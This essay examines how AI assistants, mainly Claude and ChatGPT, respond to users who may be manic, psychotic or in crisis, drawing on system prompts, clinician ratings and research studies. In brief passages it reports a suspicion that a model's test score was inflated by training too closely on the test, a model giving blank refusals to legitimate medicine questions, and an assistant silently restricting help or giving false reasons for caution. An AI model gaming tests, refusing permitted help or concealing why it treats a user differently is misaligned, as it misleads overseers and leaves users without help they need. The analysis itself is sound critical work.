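Anthropic guides Claude partly through a system prompt, instructions that it adds to the start of every conversation. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), dated 9 November, covers users who show signs of mania, psychosis or another loss of contact with reality without realising it. Claude should avoid reinforcing their false beliefs, but can sympathise with their feelings. It "should share its concerns with the person openly" and can suggest that they talk to a professional or someone they trust, but it is not allowed to diagnose anyone.

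Of the seven possible responses, this is closest to telling the user. The same prompt calls for quite different responses to other signs:

| What Claude notices | What Anthropic wants it to do | Kind of response |
|---|---|---|
| The user may be a child | Keep the conversation suitable for young people | Adapt silently |
| Signs of disordered eating | Give no specific numbers or plans for food or exercise in the rest of the conversation | Restrict |
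| Distress, along with a question about tall buildings or medicines, for example | Withhold the information and talk about the distress | Restrict |
| A purely factual question about suicide | Answer, then mention that the topic is sensitive and offer to help find support | General information |
| A possible mental health crisis | Express concern directly and offer resources | Tell |

Claude gives the note to anyone who asks a factual question about suicide, so the note implies nothing about the person asking. The eating rule is harder on people Claude misreads. A marathon runner who seems too interested in calories would get vague advice about food for the rest of the conversation, and Anthropic does not tell Claude to explain why.

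The prompt for another model, Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), is stricter about labels. Claude should not name a diagnosis the user has not disclosed, or even casually call their experience "depression" unless they use the word first. It should also avoid claims about anyone's mental state. Yet this prompt, too, tells Claude to be open about its concerns when a user may be manic or psychotic. Claude can follow both rules only by describing what worries it without naming an illness. It could tell a man that it is worried because he has hardly slept and is about to spend his savings, but not that he seems manic. This limit is sensible because he can check for himself whether those facts are true.

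In the Opus 5 prompt, but not the Fable 5.1 prompt, Anthropic instructs Claude to avoid "safety assessment questions" if it suspects a mental health crisis. The prompt doesn't include a reason. Anthropic may think that a chatbot shouldn't conduct a clinical interview because it can't act on the answers. But the rule fits poorly with California's demand for "evidence-based methods", which favours structured questions. Claude can still be kind and offer a helpline without asking anything, but it then has to judge the danger from what the user volunteers.

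According to Anthropic's *System Prompts*, these prompts apply only to Claude's own website and mobile apps, so other companies that build products on Claude do not get them automatically. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5 and Fable 5, some replies about suicide and self-harm were worse than those of earlier models, and the company dealt with the problem largely by changing the prompt. A developer building a companion app on the same model would have to write similar instructions for the same protection.

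### OpenAI's rules and a sample reply

OpenAI publishes its rules in a document called the Model Spec. In October 2025 it extended the section on self-harm to cover delusions and mania, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. ChatGPT should acknowledge the user's feelings without reinforcing inaccurate or potentially harmful ideas. OpenAI also wants it to pay closer attention to indirect signs of suicide risk. In August 2026 the company clarified how its models should handle false or unsupported premises. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) acknowledges that the company's released models do not yet fully meet its rules.

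OpenAI published a sample conversation with a user who believes aircraft are targeting them, stealing their thoughts and inserting new ones. ChatGPT's reply plainly rejects the belief: "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts." It then offers a breathing exercise, suggests talking to a professional, a friend or a doctor, gives a helpline number, and asks which part is most frightening.

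ChatGPT's reply never mentions psychosis and instead suggests that stress and anxiety can make ordinary things feel hostile. The user had said they were stressed, but nothing in the conversation shows that stress is causing their belief that outside forces insert thoughts, which is a well-known symptom of psychosis. The explanation may calm the user, but it could also make a medical problem sound less serious. An assistant that avoids naming an illness should therefore be equally careful about naming a harmless cause.

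### How clinicians rated the replies

OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists to review more than 1,800 replies to difficult conversations. They compared a new version of GPT-5 with GPT-4o, an older model. OpenAI also used automated tests to compare the new version with the GPT-5 it had released that August:

| Subject | Fall in undesired replies since GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | Automated score, August version | Automated score, October version |
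|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar problems | 39% (677 replies) | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% (630 replies) | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 42% (507 replies) | 50% | 97% |

In *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*, a critic on the forum LessWrong suspects that the jump from 27% to 92% came from training the model too closely on the test. The suspicion is reasonable, because the automated score implies that failures fell by almost 90%, while the clinicians saw a fall of about 40%. But the two comparisons start from different models, which could explain part of the gap. OpenAI also estimated that failures fell by 65% in real conversations about these problems, which is between the two figures.

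The clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, which may not be far above chance. Two people who each approved 80% of replies at random would agree 68% of the time, and two who each approved half would agree 50% of the time. OpenAI does not report how many replies its experts approved, so nobody else can calculate how far their agreement exceeded chance. Two experts would still disagree about roughly one reply in four. A score of 92% therefore shows how often ChatGPT follows OpenAI's definition of a good reply, and many clinicians would dispute individual cases.

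*HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 610 invented conversations about mental health. Other AI models graded the replies against lists of points written by physicians. The best five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, earned between 61% and 63% of the points and were statistically tied. The newest models tested from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot AI each scored below their predecessors. Only 19 conversations were mainly about suicide or self-harm, and the models ran without their usual system prompts, so the results are weak evidence of how the Claude and ChatGPT apps handle a crisis.

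Claude Opus 5 refused with a blank reply in 10 of the 610 conversations, mostly when somebody asked about psychiatric medicines or wrote as a clinician. That is a low rate, but a blank reply doesn't help a person with an urgent question about their medicine.

### Fiction, grief and enthusiasm

An assistant can fail by encouraging a delusion or by treating a healthy person as ill. OpenAI's scores combine every kind of undesired reply, so they could improve if the assistant encouraged fewer delusions but treated more healthy people as ill. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests about sensitive topics. That is reassuring, but an assistant can answer a request and still wrongly assume that the user is ill.

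A widow might say she heard her husband's voice in the kitchen. Many bereaved people have such experiences without being psychotic. If an assistant answers warmly but urges her to see a psychiatrist, she may feel that she is going mad, even though it has not refused her anything. A novelist who pastes in a paranoid character's diary could get similar advice. Anthropic's prompts contain one explicit safeguard against such mistakes: reasonable disagreement with Claude does not count as losing touch with reality.

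Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users* acknowledges that people's intentions are often ambiguous. Companies could measure how well their assistants handle this ambiguity by having clinicians write matched pairs of conversations. In each pair, one user would be ill and the other would be a novelist, a mourner or an excited inventor who uses many of the same phrases. Companies could then report how often their assistants raised concerns about the users who were ill (the sensitivity) and about the others (the false-positive rate).

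### What models can learn from private messages

In *Seeing Is Not Knowing* (2026), Ding, Zelazny and colleagues measured what language models can infer about young people from their private messages. They used the Instagram archives of 80 adolescents from a larger study of depression and suicide risk, about 2.4 million messages in all. The participants had completed eight questionnaires about the past month, and ten language models searched each person's messages from that month to predict the answers.

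The best search method gave these results, averaged over the models:

| What the questionnaire measured | Answers predicted exactly | Correlation between predicted and real scores |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination on social media | 85% | 0.31 |
| Insults, exclusion and other bad experiences with peers | 75% | 0.27 |
| Talking online about mental health | 38% | 0.38 |
| Problematic internet use | 34% | −0.23 |
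| Support from friends and followers | 28% | −0.22 |
| Social media disturbing sleep | 24% | 0.05 |
| Comparing oneself with others | 22% | −0.14 |
| Feeling of belonging | 16% | 0.05 |

The correlation measures how well the models could tell which teenagers had higher scores. It would be 1 if predicted and real scores rose together perfectly, and about 0 if they were unrelated. The models had some success with events that appear in messages, such as an insult or a conversation about self-harm. Even for these, the best correlation was 0.38, so the predictions accounted for only about 14% of the variation in teenagers' scores. The models could barely predict experiences that depend on how a person feels.

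Ding and colleagues then studied 204 written records of the models' reasoning. In one, the model found friends offering help and predicted a support score of 3.8, but the teenager's score was 0. Another model gave the maximum score of 7 for belonging, based on affectionate messages, to someone who had reported 2. A third counted friends' disclosures about suicide together with the participant's own and predicted 3.5 instead of 0. Models also treated missing evidence as proof that there was no problem. One found no message linking social media to anxiety and predicted 0 for problematic use, but the teenager had scored 3.33.

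The models in these studies were not Claude or ChatGPT, and the questionnaires did not produce diagnoses. The larger study also excluded anyone in a current manic or psychotic episode, so the results do not show how well a model could recognise one. But the main problem would probably remain with better models. A message can show that a friend offered support, but a model can't tell whether it helped if the teenager never wrote about that.

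Ding and colleagues suggest that a system should separate what it has observed, what it has inferred and what it cannot establish, and that it should be able to leave a question unresolved or ask the person. They have not tested whether this works. An assistant in a conversation is well placed to try it, because the user is there to answer.

### Three weeks of late-night messages

Suppose a woman writes to an assistant every night for three weeks about a company she is founding. She sleeps about four hours a night, has spent $40,000 on equipment, and says that her plan will end food waste worldwide. She could be manic, or she could be a founder with a deadline on Friday. Her messages support less than they seem to:

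| What she has said or done | What it supports | What the model would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Sends messages between 1 and 4 a.m. | She is awake at those hours | She does not sleep during the day |
| Says she slept four hours again | She is sleeping little | She feels rested, not exhausted |
| Bought $40,000 of equipment | She made a large purchase | She cannot afford it, or would not normally spend like this |
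| Says her plan will end food waste worldwide | She is very ambitious | She has lost touch with reality |

To diagnose mania, psychiatrists look for a clear change from someone's usual behaviour that lasts about a week or more. They also distinguish between needing less sleep and getting less. A founder who works until four in the morning is usually tired, while a person with mania may feel wonderful. The assistant has no information about how the user feels or what she was like a month ago.

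Each of the seven responses would cost her something different:

| Response | If she is manic | If she is a founder near a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the inference | The assistant goes on helping her spend her savings | Nothing |
| Adapt silently | It stops feeding her excitement, but she doesn't learn that anything may be wrong | Its feedback may become cooler or less useful, and she can't tell why |
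| Ask | She may say she has never felt better, and lose little by being asked | A few seconds and perhaps some irritation |
| Give general information | She probably thinks that a page about sleep and mood is for someone else | She ignores it, unless she works out why it appeared |
| Tell her | She may get help before the money is gone, or be angry and stop confiding in the assistant | She may feel insulted, or begin to doubt a good plan and her own mind |
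| Restrict the service | She may be unable to finish a loan application that night, but can use another chatbot | She may miss her deadline |
| Alert someone else | Her sister may be able to stop the worst of the spending, or she may never trust the assistant again | Her sister thinks she is ill, and an apology may not undo that |

The right choice depends on how likely mania is. Let B be how much a response would help her if she is manic, and H how much it would harm her if she is well, both compared with doing nothing. The response does more good than harm on average if the probability of mania is above this threshold:

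threshold = H ÷ (H + B)

If a question does 1 unit of harm to a healthy user and 20 units of good to a manic one, the assistant should ask when the probability of mania is above 1 ÷ 21, or about 5%. If alerting her sister does 30 units of harm when she is healthy and 60 units of good when she is manic, the threshold for an alert is 30 ÷ 90, or about 33%. Nobody has measured these quantities, so the exact percentages mean little. We can be more confident that the threshold for asking is lower, because a question harms a healthy person much less than a message to her family does. That changes if the assistant asks every night, because the harm to a healthy founder adds up.

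### Staying silent unless she asks

An assistant could say nothing about her health unless she brings it up. This respects people who would rather not know, and it avoids an unsolicited diagnosis from something that isn't a doctor. But people in a manic episode often don't think they are ill, so she is unlikely to ask.

The assistant is also already involved, because if she asks for feedback on a plan to remortgage her house, its reply will either encourage her or slow her down. *AI Psychosis* (Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) studied how ordinary replies might affect vulnerable users. It identified 1,166 people who had each posted at least 100 times in Reddit forums about paranoia, hearing voices and similar experiences. A language model then imitated each person's writing in 34-turn conversations with three AI models. As the conversations went on, the imitated users' language increasingly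 resembled posts from those forums. For imitations of people who wrote about subjects like cooking or engineering, the resemblance stayed level or decreased.

The score for delusion-related language rose much less when the AI models adjusted their replies to its current level. This is some support for silent adaptation. But a language model imitating a person cannot become delusional or recover, so the study shows only how the conversation changed.

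The score would also be a poor way to choose which real users to treat differently. The classifier found 88% of the delusion-related posts in its test, and about 94% of the posts it flagged were delusion-related. Roughly half the test posts were delusion-related, so it wrongly flagged about 6% of the others. If 1 user in 1,000 were losing touch with reality, and the classifier performed as well on users as on posts, it would wrongly flag more than 60 people for every one it flagged correctly.

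An assistant can avoid most of this problem by giving everyone the reply that is safest for the manic user. It should not tell anyone that their idea will change the world unless it has good reason to think so. It can ask the founder what evidence she has that customers want her product, which is a useful question whether or not she is ill.

### Asking before saying more

The best first response is to ask about something she has said. When she mentions another four-hour night, the assistant could ask, "Are you tired, or do you feel fine on that?" She can answer without recognising that she is ill. If she is exhausted, mania becomes less likely. If she says that she hasn't felt tired for two weeks and no longer needs sleep, the assistant has a good reason to say more. She may also lie or change the subject, and the assistant should not treat evasion as a symptom.

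The assistant is justified in stating its concern openly when her answers increase that concern, when she describes something that cannot be true, or when she is about to do something she can't easily reverse. It doesn't need to offer a diagnosis. It could say that it is worried because she has slept very little for weeks and plans to remortgage her house on Monday, and suggest that she first rest and show the plan to someone who knows her well. That would be reasonable advice for a healthy founder too. If she writes that the government is altering her thoughts, the assistant should raise its concern immediately.

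Consent given beforehand can improve all of this. Someone with bipolar disorder, which includes episodes of mania, could tell the assistant while she is well which signs to watch for, how to raise them and whom to contact. Her knowledge of her own pattern is a far better guide than a general model, and she can decide how many false alarms she will tolerate. But as with ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature, people having a first episode will seldom have planned for it, and an assistant that needed advance consent to speak up would have to stay silent about their symptoms.

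A fair rule would require advance consent before an assistant tracks a user's mood over weeks or contacts another person about it, but not before it responds to what the user has just told it. A friend who hears that someone slept four hours can ask about it without permission, but would need a much better reason to keep a nightly record of that person's sleep.

### Questions, surveillance and missing follow-up

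Asking a user about signs of illness can make her feel watched. If the assistant says that she is typing faster and now writes mostly after midnight, she learns that it has been analysing things she never meant to tell it. Asking about her own words in the current conversation reveals much less, since she knows she wrote them. If the assistant draws on an earlier chat, it should say so, for example by mentioning that she described the same problem last week, so that she can correct it or switch off its memory. If the assistant avoided the question, the surveillance would continue without her knowing.

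Anthropic's prompts make it harder for Claude to explain what prompted a concern. When Claude raises concerns about mental health, it should avoid going back over the conversation, and the Opus 5 prompt also discourages it from quoting or paraphrasing users in general. The caution is understandable, because a long list of everything she had said at night would feel like an accusation. But she cannot correct a concern without knowing what prompted it, and one sentence is enough to tell her.

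Silence can also mislead, but it isn't always deceptive. People constantly make guesses about each other's health without mentioning them, and few of those guesses are reliable enough to be worth hearing. The assistant deceives the user if it praises a plan it considers delusional, or gives a false reason for a more cautious answer. It also misleads her if she asks whether the plan is sound and it reviews only the budget, when its main concern is that she seems in no state to sign anything. Her question gave it a reason to mention that concern.

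A more serious difficulty is that an assistant cannot follow up. It cannot examine her, order tests or make sure that she gets home safely, and she may close the chat and never return. Wilson and Jungner's criteria require facilities for diagnosis and treatment, and by that standard an assistant should not start a diagnosis. This is a good argument against giving her a clinical label or scoring her answers to a psychiatric questionnaire, but a weak one against suggesting that she see a doctor, who can examine and treat her. The assistant can make the suggestion more useful by offering to help her find an appointment or write down her recent sleep and spending for the doctor.

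### When the user asks what the assistant has inferred

Suppose she finally asks, "Do you think I'm manic?" If Claude or ChatGPT has suspected mania and has been answering more cautiously because of it, the simplest reply, that it cannot diagnose anyone, is true but conceals what she wants to know. Even the strict Fable 5.1 prompt lets Claude discuss a diagnosis once the user has raised it.

Ding and colleagues' distinctions suggest a better answer. The assistant could say that she has described three weeks of short nights, a large purchase and no tiredness. It could add that mania and overwork are both possible explanations, that it does not know what is normal for her, and that a doctor could tell the difference. If it has no suspicion, it should say so and make clear that this is not a medical all-clear, because she might otherwise treat its answer as a test result.

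If a user has told the assistant that she would rather not hear guesses about her health, it can respect that as long as nothing dangerous is happening. If she later asks directly, her question overrides the earlier request, but the assistant could check that she has changed her mind before it answers.

If she asks, "Have you been treating me differently?", a truthful answer is harder because the assistant may not know. Anthropic can add reminders to a conversation when a separate classifier detects something, and OpenAI has used software to move conversations that show signs of acute distress to another model. In October 2025 OpenAI said that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. That answer is honest but incomplete, because users can't tell from a model's name that the software judged them to be distressed.

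Outsiders may also be able to detect inferences that an assistant can't report. In the research on dementia and speech, a simple classifier that used some audio models' internal calculations detected impairment much better than the models did when asked. A model's answer that it had noticed nothing could therefore be truthful even if another program could use its calculations to make a diagnosis.

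For these reasons, both the assistant and the company owe the user honesty. The assistant should report any suspicion it has and any change it knows it has made, and admit that other software may have assessed her without its knowledge. The company should explain which conditions its classifiers look for and what happens after a flag, and let her see any flag it has stored about her. Anthropic tells Claude not to explain which cues led it to refuse a request for child-safety reasons, because the explanation could help someone get around the refusal. A similar worry may justify keeping some warning signs of suicide secret, but it gives the company no reason to hide the answer when a woman asks whether its software has flagged her as possibly manic.
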